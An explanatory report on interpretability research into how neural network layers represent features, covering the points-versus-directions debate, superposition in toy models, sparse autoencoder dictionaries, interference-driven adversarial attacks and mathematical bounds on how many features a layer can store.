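# Features as points and superposition in neural network layers

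## What does it mean to call a feature a point or a direction?

An artificial neural network turns one list of numbers into another through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's numbers by weights set during training, adds up the products and passes on a new list, called the activation vector. Each entry in this vector is the output of one neuron. A language model first splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer then produces one activation vector per token. If a layer has d neurons, its activation vector has d entries, and we can picture it as a point in a space with d axes, much as two numbers mark a place on a map. In a simple network that runs from input to output, the later layers must compute everything from this vector, as Bau (2024) explains in *Geometry of Distributed Representations*. This is why researchers in interpretability,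 the study of how networks work internally, usually look at one layer at a time.

Features are properties of the input that the network represents, such as "this is a month name" or "this text is in French". Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition of a feature. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions and were tentative even about the one they preferred. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) describe a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024. The feature becomes active when the bridge is mentioned in any of several languages or shown in a picture.

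Some neurons stand for a single feature, which makes them easier to interpret, but they seem to be rare in language models. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. Researchers therefore look for a feature in a pattern across all the neurons of a layer. This report calls such a pattern, which is a list of d numbers, a code. The full set of m codes for a layer is its codebook, or dictionary. When a single neuron does stand for a feature, that feature's code has a 1 in the neuron's position and 0 everywhere else.

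### Three readings of one formula

Given a codebook, one can try to write the activation vector a as a sum:

a = z1·v1 + z2·v2 + ... + zm·vm

Here v1 to vm are the codes, and each z is a strength, the number that multiplies a code in the sum. Many papers use nearly the same formula. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), for instance, defines the strength as a measure of how much the feature's pattern is present in the input. For any one token, most strengths should be zero. Bau's example is a feature for a dog's head, which most photographs don't contain. A description is sparse when only a few of the m strengths, say k, are nonzero.

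Whether a feature is a point or a direction depends on which values the strengths may take. The strictest rule sets exactly one strength to 1 and all the others to 0. The activation vector is then always one of m fixed points, and each code represents a whole state of affairs. A looser rule sets k strengths to 1 and the rest to 0, so the activation vector is a sum of k points. Most researchers use a third rule, which lets a few strengths take any positive value. A feature then has a direction but no fixed position along it, because its code defines a ray from the origin and its strength sets the distance along that ray.

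A toy layer with two neurons and three codes is enough to see the difference:

- month name: v1 = (1, 0)
- French text: v2 = (0, 1)
- question: v3 = (0.6, 0.8)

| View | Allowed strengths | Activation vectors this gives |
|---|---|---|
| One point per state | one is 1, the rest are 0 | (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) |
| Sum of points, k = 2 | two are 1, the rest are 0 | (1, 1), (1.6, 0.8), (0.6, 1.8) |
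| Directions, at most two active | up to two take any positive value | every vector without a negative entry |

Suppose the token is "August" in "Is it August?". With one point per state, the toy layer would need a fourth code for a month name inside a question, and a fifth for a month name in French. With a sum of points, the token's vector is v1 + v3 = (1.6, 0.8). No other pair of codes adds up to that vector, so anyone with the codebook can recover both features from it.

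With directions, (1.6, 0.8) is available too, but it can also be read as 1.6·v1 + 0.8·v2, a strong month name in fairly French text. Both readings use two codes, so a preference for sparse descriptions does not decide between them. Directions allow this ambiguity, but they can also express more. The vector (1, 0.2) can stand for a month name in text with the odd French word in it, and no sum of two points is close to that vector.

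If a network uses one point per state, the number of points it needs grows quickly. A 2023 note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the online journal of Anthropic's interpretability team, compares storing coloured shapes as pairs ("green square") with storing colours and shapes separately and combining them. Ten colours and ten shapes need 100 codes if stored as pairs, but only 20 if stored separately. Similarly, a codebook of 100 codes gives 100 possible vectors if one code is on at a time, and up to 161,700 if three are.

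### Where the two names come from

The standard tool for finding codes belongs to the directions view. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that researchers train on a large stock of activation vectors from the layer they want to study. It computes strengths from an activation vector and then rebuilds the vector from them. In its common form:

z = ReLU(E·a + b)

â = c + z1·v1 + z2·v2 + ... + zm·vm

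E is a table of weights with one row for each code, b and c are lists of constants, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Training adjusts E, b, c and the codes to keep two quantities small: the squared distance between a and its copy â, and a penalty proportional to z1 + ... + zm. Minimizing the distance alone would favor using as many codes as helped, but the penalty grows with every strength, so most strengths end up at or near zero. Usually m is far larger than d; by mid-2024, Anthropic's researchers had trained one such network that resolved 13 million features. The equations don't tie a code to one strength, so the same code can have a strength of 0.4 for one token and 7 for the next.

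In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) chose the opposite design. They replaced a layer's output with an unweighted sum of the k codes most similar to it, sometimes with k = 1, and trained the network further to work under this restriction. In an appendix on related work, they describe sparse autoencoders and similar methods as based on "features-as-directions" and codebook features as based on "features-as-points". On their account, an active code is a vector of fixed length that the layer adds to its output, and it can hold one bit of information, which is whether the feature is present.

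The name "features as points" is a little unfortunate, because every activation vector is a point in the ordinary geometric sense on any view of features. Here, "point" means the code. In the toy layer, (0.6, 0.8) is a point in both senses, but (1.6, 0.8) is only a point in activation space and not a feature.

### Addition and scaling

Researchers usually defend the directions view under the name "linear representation hypothesis". In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted two new papers that used the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025, and found several different definitions of it. The popular one comes from Elhage and colleagues, who called a representation linear if features correspond to directions in activation space.

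Chris Olah, one of that paper's authors, went back to the definition in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) and called it confusing. It mixed up the claim that a feature is one-dimensional, a single line in the space, with the claim that features behave linearly in the mathematician's sense. What prompted him was work by Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, who argued that language models arrange some features, such as the days of the week, in a circle. Olah thought that linear behaviour mattered much more than one-dimensionality, and he spelled it out as two requirements:

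- Composition as addition: the network represents several features together by adding their vectors.
- Intensity as scaling: a feature that is present more intensely has the same vector, multiplied by a larger number.

A circle of weekdays can meet both conditions. Each place on the circle has its own ray from the origin, so lengthening a vector along the Tuesday ray makes Tuesday stronger without turning it into Wednesday. Olah wrote that if networks turned out not to be linear in this sense, it would be "back to the drawing board" for much of the field, starting with how to interpret a network's weights. He also said he did not expect his definitions to last.

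If features are points, adding their vectors is meaningful but scaling them is not. The layer still stores a month name in a question as v1 + v3, but 0.5·v1 and 3·v1 don't represent anything because the codebook has no entries for them.

Additivity does not entail scaling when features are simply present or absent. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) point out in *From superposition to sparse codes* that it does for continuous functions. If f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for all x and y, then f(2x) = f(x + x) = 2f(x). By the same reasoning, f(x/2) is half of f(x), all other fractions follow, and continuity extends the result to irrational multiples. But every step relies on adding a feature to itself or taking a part of it, and an on-or-off feature such as "this is a month name" allows neither. For these features, additivity is only a rule about combining different ones.

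Klindt and colleagues tested linearity in this form. They fed an image-recognition network a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball and a picture of both, then compared the third activation vector with the sum of the first two. The two closely matched. Over ten such examples, the match was significantly better than the baseline in the network's activations (p < 0.00001) but not in the raw pixels (p ≈ 0.88). Ten examples is a small sample, but it is hard to attribute the result to the pictures themselves. The result supports only the half of linearity that both views share, because the test varied whether the elephant was present, not the degree to which it was present.

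*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) even formalises the hypothesis without scaling, as a sum of concept vectors with no strengths. This is the sum-of-points view under the direction view's name. The paper then raises an objection that applies to both views. If the codes for digits are simply added, 2, 1, 7 and 2, 7, 1 produce the same vector, because order doesn't affect a sum. Giving every pairing of digit and position its own code fixes this, but it makes the codebook much longer and loses what "7 in second place" and "7 in third place" have in common. Zhang and McCoy instead propose building each code from a vector for the content and a vector for the position, so the final vector is still a sum, but of bound pairs.

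Anthropic's researchers forced the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form. The model answered that it was the bridge. This shows that a feature's strength affects the output, but it is less clear whether strength represents intensity, because the feature does not get that strong in ordinary use.

The strength of some features plainly means something other than intensity. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes presence-coding features, which record whether something is so, from value-coding features, which record a quantity. For example, networks that do modular addition (clock arithmetic) store cosines along certain directions. Doubling a stored cosine of 0.4 gives 0.8, which is a different cosine rather than a more intense version of the same one, and tripling it gives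 1.2, which is outside the range of a cosine. In a second experiment, a small network learned the relative positions of American cities. A linear readout (a weighted sum of the activation vector's entries) recovered the coordinates of cities it had not been fitted on, with an R² of 0.98 (1 is perfect). Prieto and colleagues conclude that value-coding features may be an exception to mathematical linearity. These features fit the features-as-points view at least as badly, because a quantity such as longitude can't be described as on or off.

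The points view has trouble representing several features at once, even when each feature is only on or off. If a layer holds one point at a time, it cannot represent a month name, French text and a question as separate features that occur together. If it holds a sum of points, the codes overlap, because at most d codes can all be at right angles to one another and a codebook usually has many more. In the toy layer, a month name in French text gives v1 + v2 = (1, 1). The simplest linear readout for a feature uses the entries of its code as weights. This correctly gives 1 for "month name" and for "French text", but it gives 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 for "question", so the absent feature scores higher than either of those present. Elhage and colleagues call such errors interference, and they call the storage of more features than dimensions superposition. Each overlap can be much smaller in a layer with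 thousands of neurons, where most pairs of codes can be nearly at right angles. Comparing (1, 1) with all three possible sums of two codes would still identify it correctly, but a large codebook has far too many sums to list, and the next layer of the network begins by computing weighted sums, as the linear readout does.

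## Why would a layer hold more features than it has dimensions?

A language model can use far more properties of text than any of its layers has neurons. Its training text covers chemistry, cricket scores, legal Latin and many thousands of towns, and each property it represents helps a little in predicting the next token. Almost all of these properties are absent almost all of the time, so if each had its own dimension, most of the layer would be unused for any given token. Features that share dimensions use this spare capacity but interfere with one another. Beckmann and Queloz point out that networks can limit the interference by overlapping features that rarely occur together. They also take superposition, where it occurs, as a sign of how useful the extra features are, since the interference alone would only make a network worse.

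The smallest case has two features and one dimension. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through it for features that are either on or off, each active with probability p independently of the other. One feature has the code 1 and the other −1, so the layer's single number is 1, −1 or 0. Applying ReLU to this number gives the first feature, and applying ReLU to its negative gives the second. Both readings are right unless both features are active, which happens with probability p². The codes then cancel and both features are missed, so the expected squared error is 2p². If the dimension instead represents only one feature and the other is always reported as absent, the expected squared error is p. Sharing the dimension is therefore better whenever p is below 1/2. If each feature is active one time in a hundred, the error is 0.0002 with sharing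 and 0.01 without it, a fiftyfold difference.

This works only because the ReLU sets negative readings to zero. Without it, the best linear readout explains just half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. A poor linear readout is therefore weak evidence that a feature is missing from a layer.

### Storing and recovering features in a toy network

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to find such arrangements themselves. They made up their own features because nobody has a list of a language model's true features. Each input is a list of m strengths, one per feature. A strength is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise uniformly random between 0 and 1. The features are therefore directions rather than points, although they call the uniform distribution an arbitrary choice. Each feature also has an importance I, because some properties matter more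 to a task than others.

The network squeezes the m strengths into d dimensions, with d smaller than m, by summing the codes into an activation vector a as before. It then tries to recover each strength:

ẑi = ReLU(vi·a + bi)

This is the simplest linear readout with a constant and a ReLU added. Training adjusts the codes and constants to minimize the average of

I1(z1 − ẑ1)² + I2(z2 − ẑ2)² + ... + Im(zm − ẑm)²

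For comparison, they trained the same network without the ReLU.

One set of networks had 20 features and 5 dimensions, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before it. The networks without a ReLU kept the five most important features, at right angles to one another, and dropped the rest, whatever the sparsity. The networks with a ReLU did the same when all features were active all the time, but stored more than five as features became active less often. The less important features began to share dimensions first, and at high sparsity all the features overlapped. Networks with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved similarly.

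An even smaller network had five features and two dimensions. When the features were dense, it stored two and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite codes. At 90%, it stored all five, with their codes pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

The two kinds of network differ because overlap between codes affects their loss differently. Without a ReLU, the loss behaves roughly like a sum of two parts. One part shrinks as more features get codes of full length, and the other grows with the squared overlap between every pair of codes. Because the overlap is squared, negative overlaps raise the loss as much as positive ones, and storing an extra feature never reduces the first part by more than it increases the second. With a ReLU, the error from overlap depends on how many features are active at once. If only one is active, a code that points away from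 it gets a negative reading, which the ReLU turns into the correct answer, zero. Rare features are seldom active together. With 20 features that are each active 1% of the time, two or more are active in only about 1.7% of inputs.

Small positive overlaps also do little harm, because a negative constant b can cancel them. In the pentagon, neighbouring codes of length 1 have an overlap of 0.31, so one feature at full strength makes each neighbour read 0.31 instead of 0. Lengthening every code to about 1.2 and setting b to −0.45 fixes this, since the active feature then reads 1 and the other four read 0. If the features were only on or off, the pentagon would therefore recover any single one perfectly. But a feature with a strength of 0.5 reads only 0.28, and any feature weaker than 0.31 reads 0.

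A feature switches abruptly from being dropped to sharing a dimension. Elhage and colleagues studied this switch with two features in one dimension, training ten networks at each setting. They varied the second feature's importance from 0.1 to 10 times the first's, and the chance p of a feature being active from 1 down to 0.01. The on-or-off version above explains the boundary. If the first feature has importance 1 and the second has importance I, the loss is (1 + I)p² for sharing and I·p for dropping the second feature. Sharing therefore has the lower loss when p is below I/(1 + I), which is 1/2 for equally important features but only 1/11 when the second is a tenth as important. At the boundary the two solutions have the same loss but very different codes, so the best code for the second feature jumps from length 0 to length 1. If the features' strengths vary, the boundary moves but the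 jump remains. Elhage and colleagues call this jump a phase change, and found it in both their trained networks and their formulas.

There turned out to be several ways of sharing. They gave 400 equally important features 30 dimensions, and measured each feature's share of a dimension by dividing the squared length of its code by the sum of the squared overlaps of all codes (its own included) with its direction. In a triangle of codes at 120 degrees, each pair overlaps by −1/2, so a feature's share is 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. The shares that came out of training clustered at a handful of fractions, each with its own shape:

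| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions they share | Share per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Opposite pairs were the most common solution over a wide range of sparsity. A layer can hold many of these small groups at right angles to one another, so a feature interferes only with the few others in its group. When several features are active at once, errors from different groups therefore do not add up. Elhage and colleagues suspected that this picture was "too elegant to be true" and at least partly specific to their toy network.

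Real features differ in frequency and are often correlated, which distorts the shapes. With five features in two dimensions, making one feature rarer moved the others closer to it. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the pentagon collapsed into two opposite pairs, and the layer no longer represented the rare feature. Features that never occurred together tended to get opposite codes, while features that always occurred together got codes at right angles if there was room and side by side if there wasn't.

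Prieto and colleagues later found that interference between correlated features can improve the reconstruction, whereas the original toy models mostly treated interference as noise to filter out. If French text usually comes with accented letters, an overlap between the codes for these two features mostly shifts each reading in the right direction. They saw this in synthetic data and in internet text, especially when dimensions were scarce and when training penalized large weights. So overlap does not always reduce accuracy in exchange for space.

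### What the size of a dictionary can tell us

The classic evidence from language models is less direct than the evidence from toy networks, where the researcher knows how many features there are. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a transformer, the standard kind of language model, with a single layer of 512 neurons. They trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion of its activation vectors, with dictionaries ranging from 512 codes to 131,072 (256 per neuron).

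Most of their analysis concerned a dictionary with 4,096 codes. One code responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the code was active. No single neuron was equivalent to this code. The neuron whose activity tracked it most closely responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

They then trained a second transformer from a different random start, made a dictionary for it and looked for each code's closest counterpart. The median correlation between counterparts was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons matched the same way. So about 2,000 codes, four times the number of neurons, had a counterpart with a correlation of at least 0.72. This is decent evidence for superposition, but several codes could share one counterpart. Both transformers also learned from the same text, so some of the agreement may come from patterns in the text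 rather than from what the networks do with them.

The features a dictionary finds depend on how many codes it has. With 512 codes, the dictionary had one for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. With 4,096 codes it had three: one responded mainly to letters, another mainly to digits, and the third to base64 that encoded ordinary text. With 16,384 codes there were many more. Bricken and colleagues called this feature splitting. They conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return some ideal set of "true features", and that smaller dictionaries summarize it. If that is right, choosing the correct dictionary size matters less than one might think, but no dictionary they trained showed where the splitting would stop.

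Larger dictionaries have not settled the question, because researchers choose the number of codes before training. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries for Alibaba's Qwen3 language models. For the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, they trained dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 codes at three places in each of 28 layers. The larger dictionaries have about 5.5 million codes in total, but that total is the number of dictionaries multiplied by the size the researchers chose.

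Larger dictionaries were not always better, either. He and colleagues replaced the model's activation vectors with the dictionary's copies of them and measured how well the model still predicted text. For the outputs of attention, the part of a layer that brings in information from other tokens, the 65,000-code dictionaries gave less stable results than the 16,000-code ones at the same sparsity. They tentatively suggest that the larger dictionaries split stable features into finer and less consistent pieces.

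Even a layer with no superposition can produce a large dictionary. If a layer has one neuron for each of the ten colours and ten shapes, and every input is a single coloured shape, its 20 features fit in 20 dimensions without overlapping. A dictionary with 20 codes of length 1 describes each input with two codes at strength 1, so its sparsity penalty is proportional to 2. A dictionary with 100 codes can have one code of length 1 for each colour-shape pair. Using that code at strength 1.41 rebuilds the vector equally well with a smaller penalty. A researcher who allowed 100 codes could find 100 interpretable ones, five times the number of neurons, and wrongly conclude that the layer was in superposition.

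Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues (2026), who kept a sparse autoencoder's directions close to their random starting values. The autoencoder still scored nearly as well as a fully trained one on several standard evaluations. A good score is therefore not enough to show that an autoencoder's codes are the network's own features, let alone that the network has as many features as the autoencoder has codes.

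A better argument uses features we can count without a dictionary. The last step of a language model turns an activation vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Vocabularies usually have tens of thousands of tokens or more, while the vectors have at most thousands of entries, so the codes for the tokens can't all be at right angles to each other. If each token counts as a feature, this step has more features than dimensions.

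Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to connect this crowding to performance. In their toy model of strong superposition, the squared overlap between two codes in a layer of d dimensions averages 1/d, and the loss falls in proportion to 1/d. In real language models, they measured a loss proportional to 1/d raised to the power 0.91 (± 0.04), close to the predicted 1. The match is encouraging, but it tests only the last step of the model, the relationship between width and loss, and something other than interference could produce a similar curve.

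### Polysemantic neurons without a shortage of dimensions

Many researchers first took superposition seriously because it explains polysemantic neurons. If a layer has more features than neurons, some neurons must take part in several features. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. For example, two features with codes (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have their own neuron. Rotating both codes by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), so both neurons now respond to both features. The codes are still at right angles, so a linear readout recovers both features without error, and there are still only two features in two dimensions.

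*Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* (Chan, 2024) describes several ways neurons could become polysemantic without superposition. For instance, a small network can multiply two numbers x and y by squaring x + y and x − y and taking a quarter of the difference. Its neurons respond to both x and y, even though two dimensions are enough to represent the two numbers separately. A network might also store features nonlinearly, or memorize inputs in a way that doesn't break down into features at all. Chan didn't demonstrate any of this in a real model, and thought that superposition probably causes a substantial part of the polysemanticity that researchers observe.

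Bricken and colleagues give a reason to expect polysemantic neurons even in a network without superposition. They imagine a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features, A to D, that never occur together and each predict a different next token. If the neuron turns on only for A, the network predicts perfectly after A and has to guess among three tokens otherwise, so its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron turns on for both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, and its loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69. Bricken and colleagues had also trained networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which removed superposition, but the neurons still did not have clear meanings.

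That result also matters for features as points, because it shows that fixing a code's strength does not by itself give the code a single meaning. The neuron in the example is already either on or off, and nothing overlaps with it, yet it stands for "A or B".

### Changing the amount of interference

Dictionaries and polysemantic neurons are indirect evidence. A more direct approach is to change how much features interfere and measure the effect. In *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) did this for adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input that make a network give the wrong answer.

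A network was trained to identify which group of input numbers had the largest sum, with one group for each class. Its information had to pass through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes, such as two dimensions for seven classes. Because the right answer depends only on the sums, the researchers could check that an attack had fooled the network without changing the right answer.

If attacks exploit interference, the codes should predict them. The most efficient attack for pushing an input from class j to class k changes each input number in proportion to the overlap between its code and vk − vj. Stevinson and colleagues calculated this ideal attack and compared it with attacks found by a standard search method that uses no information about superposition. The average cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for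 30 in 10 and 0.92 for 90 in 30. For random changes it was 0.

They also removed the interference by using as many dimensions as classes. The codes came out at right angles, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. This result is weaker evidence than two other tests, because such a network can compute every sum exactly, so any change that alters its answer also alters the right answer. In the first of those tests, the number of dimensions was fixed, and accuracy under attack fell steadily as the number of classes grew. In the second, they forced one class to keep a code at right angles to all the rest, and attacks between other classes did not alter that class's inputs.

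Interference also helped to explain why an attack on one network often works on another. Networks representing seven classes in two dimensions arranged their codes differently from one random start to the next when trained on uncorrelated inputs, and only 18% of attacks transferred between networks. When the inputs were correlated in pairs, 32% transferred. When all the inputs followed a single cyclic pattern, the networks arranged their codes in nearly the same way every time, and 94% of attacks transferred.

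For a more realistic test, they took an image-recognition network that sorted small pictures into ten classes and inserted a narrow layer just before its output. With 10, 5, 3 and 2 dimensions in this layer, accuracy on ordinary pictures was 81%, 76%, 67% and 54%. Accuracy under attack, as a share of ordinary accuracy, also fell as the layer narrowed, and attacks carried over more often. However, the crowding was artificial and affected only the ten output classes. Superposition is also not the only source of such weakness, since a network that did clock arithmetic with its features at right angles was still vulnerable to attack.

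In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) tried to reduce interference directly in a language model. They took a dictionary of 65,536 codes for Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, and trained it further with a penalty on the overlaps between codes. They then inserted it after layer 13 of 26, so that everything the model passed to later layers went through 20 active codes per token. They also adapted the model to work with the dictionary. Overlap between codes fell as the penalty rose, while accuracy on a school mathematics test did not change significantly.

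Miller and colleagues tested whether the codes now interfered less by swapping the codes for 12 first names with codes for other concepts. In one example, the model replaced "Mike" with "Aquaman" throughout a word problem and still got the right answer. They report that the swaps had more isolated effects when the penalty was stronger, so at least some of the overlap in the original dictionary was unnecessary for this task. But they had adapted both the dictionary and the model to mathematics problems, which need only a small part of what a language model stores. A model that had to keep everything else as well might need more of the overlap.

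## How many features fit, and do more fit if they are on or off?

Three codes in a plane are enough to show what changes when features are only on or off. The codes have length 1 and are at 120 degrees to one another, like the triangles that training produced in toy networks:

- v1 = (1, 0)
- v2 = (−0.5, 0.87)
- v3 = (−0.5, −0.87)

Each pair overlaps by −0.5, and the three codes add up to zero. Three on-or-off features have eight combinations. The simplest linear readout of feature 1 returns the first entry of the activation vector.

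| Features on | Activation vector | Reading of feature 1 | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | (−0.5, −0.87) | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | (0.5, −0.87) | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | (−1, 0) | −1 | 0 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 |

The eight combinations give only seven points, the centre and the six corners of a regular hexagon. Turning on all three features gives the same vector as turning on none, so no method of reading the vector can tell these two cases apart. If at most two features are on at once, every combination has its own point.

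Even then, the readings are poor. Feature 1 reads −1 instead of 0 when features 2 and 3 are on, and 0.5 instead of 1 when it is on with one other feature. But with at most two features on, it reads at least 0.5 when it is on and at most 0 when it is off, so a threshold of 1/4 always distinguishes on from off. Part of the error is a matter of scale. Replacing each reading x by (2x + 1)/3 brings all of them to within 1/3 of the correct value and moves the threshold to 1/2.

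If the strengths can take any positive value, still with at most two features active, the sums fill the whole plane, because each pair of codes reaches every vector in the sector between them. Each vector still has only one description, so a decoder that identifies the sector can recover the strengths exactly. However, a linear readout cannot reliably detect whether feature 1 is active. If feature 1 has a strength of 0.2 and feature 2 a strength of 1, the readout for feature 1 is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, which is lower than when nothing is active. Other weights would not help, because a threshold divides the plane along a straight line and the vectors that contain feature 1 fill two thirds of the plane.

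In this small layer, a linear threshold can read features that are either on or off, but not features whose strengths can vary freely. How much of this advantage remains in a large layer depends on the kind of decoder.

### Recovering features with any decoder

In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims. Linear representation means that a layer's activation is the sum of the features' codes, each multiplied by its strength. Linear accessibility means that a linear readout can recover each strength to within an error ε. They ask how many dimensions d a layer needs for m features if at most k are active at once.

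If the layer only has to represent the features, and any decoder can be used to recover them, the answer comes from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a long, mostly zero list of numbers from a few weighted sums of it. For m features with at most k active at once, k·log(m/k) dimensions are enough, up to a constant factor. One decoder that works is basis pursuit, which finds the list of feature strengths that rebuilds the vector with the smallest sum of absolute values.

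For the triangle, choosing the strengths with the smallest total gives the right answer as long as none can be negative. Adding the same amount to all three strengths leaves the vector unchanged, so v1 + v2 has the strengths (1, 1, 0), but also (1.5, 1.5, 0.5) and (2, 2, 1). The first list is the right one, and it has the smallest total. If strengths could be negative, the method would fail, because (0, 0, −1) gives the same vector with a smaller total.

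*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) excludes such confusions in general by requiring that no combination of up to 2k codes come close to cancelling out. If two different lists of k strengths gave the same vector, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 2k codes that cancelled exactly.

It is harder to say how many dimensions on-or-off features need, because with exact arithmetic they need only one. If their codes are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, every combination has its own total, as in binary. But with 20 features the largest code is more than 500,000 times the smallest, so a disturbance that is small relative to the total would cause most of the features to be misread. A fair comparison should use codes of equal length and keep all sums some minimum distance apart.

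On these terms, on-or-off features need a number of dimensions of order k·log m / log k, which is lower than the figure for free strengths by a factor of roughly log k. Dai and Milenkovic (2008), in *Weighted Superimposed Codes and Constrained Integer Compressed Sensing*, credit this result to earlier work by Ericson and Györfi and by Füredi and Ruszinko. One half of the proof is a packing argument. Every sum of k codes of length 1 lies in a ball of radius k. If the sums are at least δ apart, we can draw a small ball of radius δ/2 around each without any of them overlapping. At most (1 + 2k/δ)^d such balls fit, while the number of ways to choose k features from m is at least (m/k)^k. Taking logarithms gives

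d ≥ k·log(m/k) / log(1 + 2k/δ)

For the other half, Dai and Milenkovic show that random codes come within a constant factor of this limit.

They also extended the result to strengths that can be any whole number from −t to t, and the order of growth stayed the same for any fixed t. So the saving comes from the gaps between permitted strengths and doesn't require limiting features to two strengths. In a large layer, a feature with seven fixed levels would do about as well as one that is only on or off.

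### Recovering features with a linear readout

Linear accessibility is closer than basis pursuit to what a network's next layer can use, but it requires more dimensions. Garg and colleagues prove that on the order of k²·log m dimensions are enough for a linear readout, and that on the order of (k²/log k)·log(m/k) are necessary.

The proof that k²·log m dimensions are enough uses random codes, with every entry either 1/√d or −1/√d. The overlap between two codes is an average of d random signs, which is usually close to 0. The chance that it exceeds a limit μ in size is at most 2·exp(−dμ²/2). There are fewer than m²/2 pairs of codes, so when d is above 4·log m / μ², at least one choice of codes keeps every overlap below μ in size. Reading a feature with its own code then gives an error of at most k·μ, because at most k active features interfere and none has a strength above 1. Setting μ to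 ε/k keeps this error below ε and makes d of order k²·log m / ε².

Showing that some codes must overlap when d is small is not enough to prove the lower bound, because a readout need not use a feature's own code as its weights. In the toy layer from the first section, the codes for "month name", (1, 0), and "question", (0.6, 0.8), overlap by 0.6. The weights (1, −0.75) still read the month name with no error from the question, and (0, 1.25) read the question with no error from the month name. Garg and colleagues construct large codebooks in which all the codes point in nearly the same direction and a linear readout still works. Each feature's weights only have to be nearly at right angles to the codes of the other features. If the weights and codes all have length 1, however, the codes must be nearly at right angles to each other for the readings to be accurate.

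Their proof therefore uses a table with a row and a column for every feature. Row i, column j holds the reading of feature i when only feature j is on. The entries on the diagonal must be close to 1, and the argument then runs as follows:

1. The readings come from vectors with d entries, so at most d rows of the table are independent. A theorem that Alon proved in 2003 shows that a table with 1s on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere needs many independent rows. If d is too small, every group of m/(4k + 1) features must therefore contain a pair in which one feature shifts the other's reading by more than ε/k.
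2. Draw a line between the two features in each such pair. Since every large group contains a line, Turán's theorem (a result about networks of points and lines) implies that there are many lines in total. Some feature must then have at least 2k others that shift its reading by more than ε/k.
3. At least k of these shift it in the same direction. Turning on those k, and leaving the feature itself off, makes its reading wrong by more than ε.

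With a million features, the formulas give these values (natural logarithms, constants omitted):

| Requirement | Order of d | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On or off, any decoder | k·log m / log k | 60 | 300 |
| Free strengths, any decoder (enough) | k·log(m/k) | 115 | 921 |
| Linear readout (necessary) | (k²/log k)·log(m/k) | 500 | 20,000 |
| Linear readout (enough) | k²·log m | 1,382 | 138,155 |

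Because the constants are missing, none of these numbers is an actual layer size, and only the growth from k = 10 to k = 100 is informative. When ten times as many features are active, the figure for free strengths with any decoder grows 8-fold, while the two figures for a linear readout grow 40-fold and 100-fold. The lower bound assumes that ε is above √5·k^(3/2)/√m, which is 0.07 for k = 10 but 2.2 for k = 100. An error of 2.2 is too large to be useful, so the 20,000 illustrates the trend and is not a proven requirement.

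The number of dimensions needed, d, depends much less on the total number of features, m, than on the number active at once, k. Since d grows with log m, doubling d roughly squares the number of features that fit at a given k.

### What rounding can and cannot save

Garg and colleagues extend the lower bound to on-or-off features in their Theorem 12. If every feature is 0 or 1, and a weighted sum with a threshold must classify each one correctly, d must still be at least of order (k²/log k)·log(m/k). This holds even though each reading only has to fall on the right side of the threshold, which in the triangle allowed errors as large as 1.

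The proof is nearly the same. We can rescale the weights so that a feature's reading is 1 when it alone is on, which puts its threshold below 1. If d is too small, some feature has k others that each shift its reading by more than about 1/k in the same direction. Depending on the direction, turning on all k either pushes the reading over the threshold when the feature is off or keeps it below the threshold when the feature is on. Adding a constant and a ReLU does not help, because the ReLU's output never falls as the weighted sum rises, so if the output can separate "on" from "off", the weighted sum already could.

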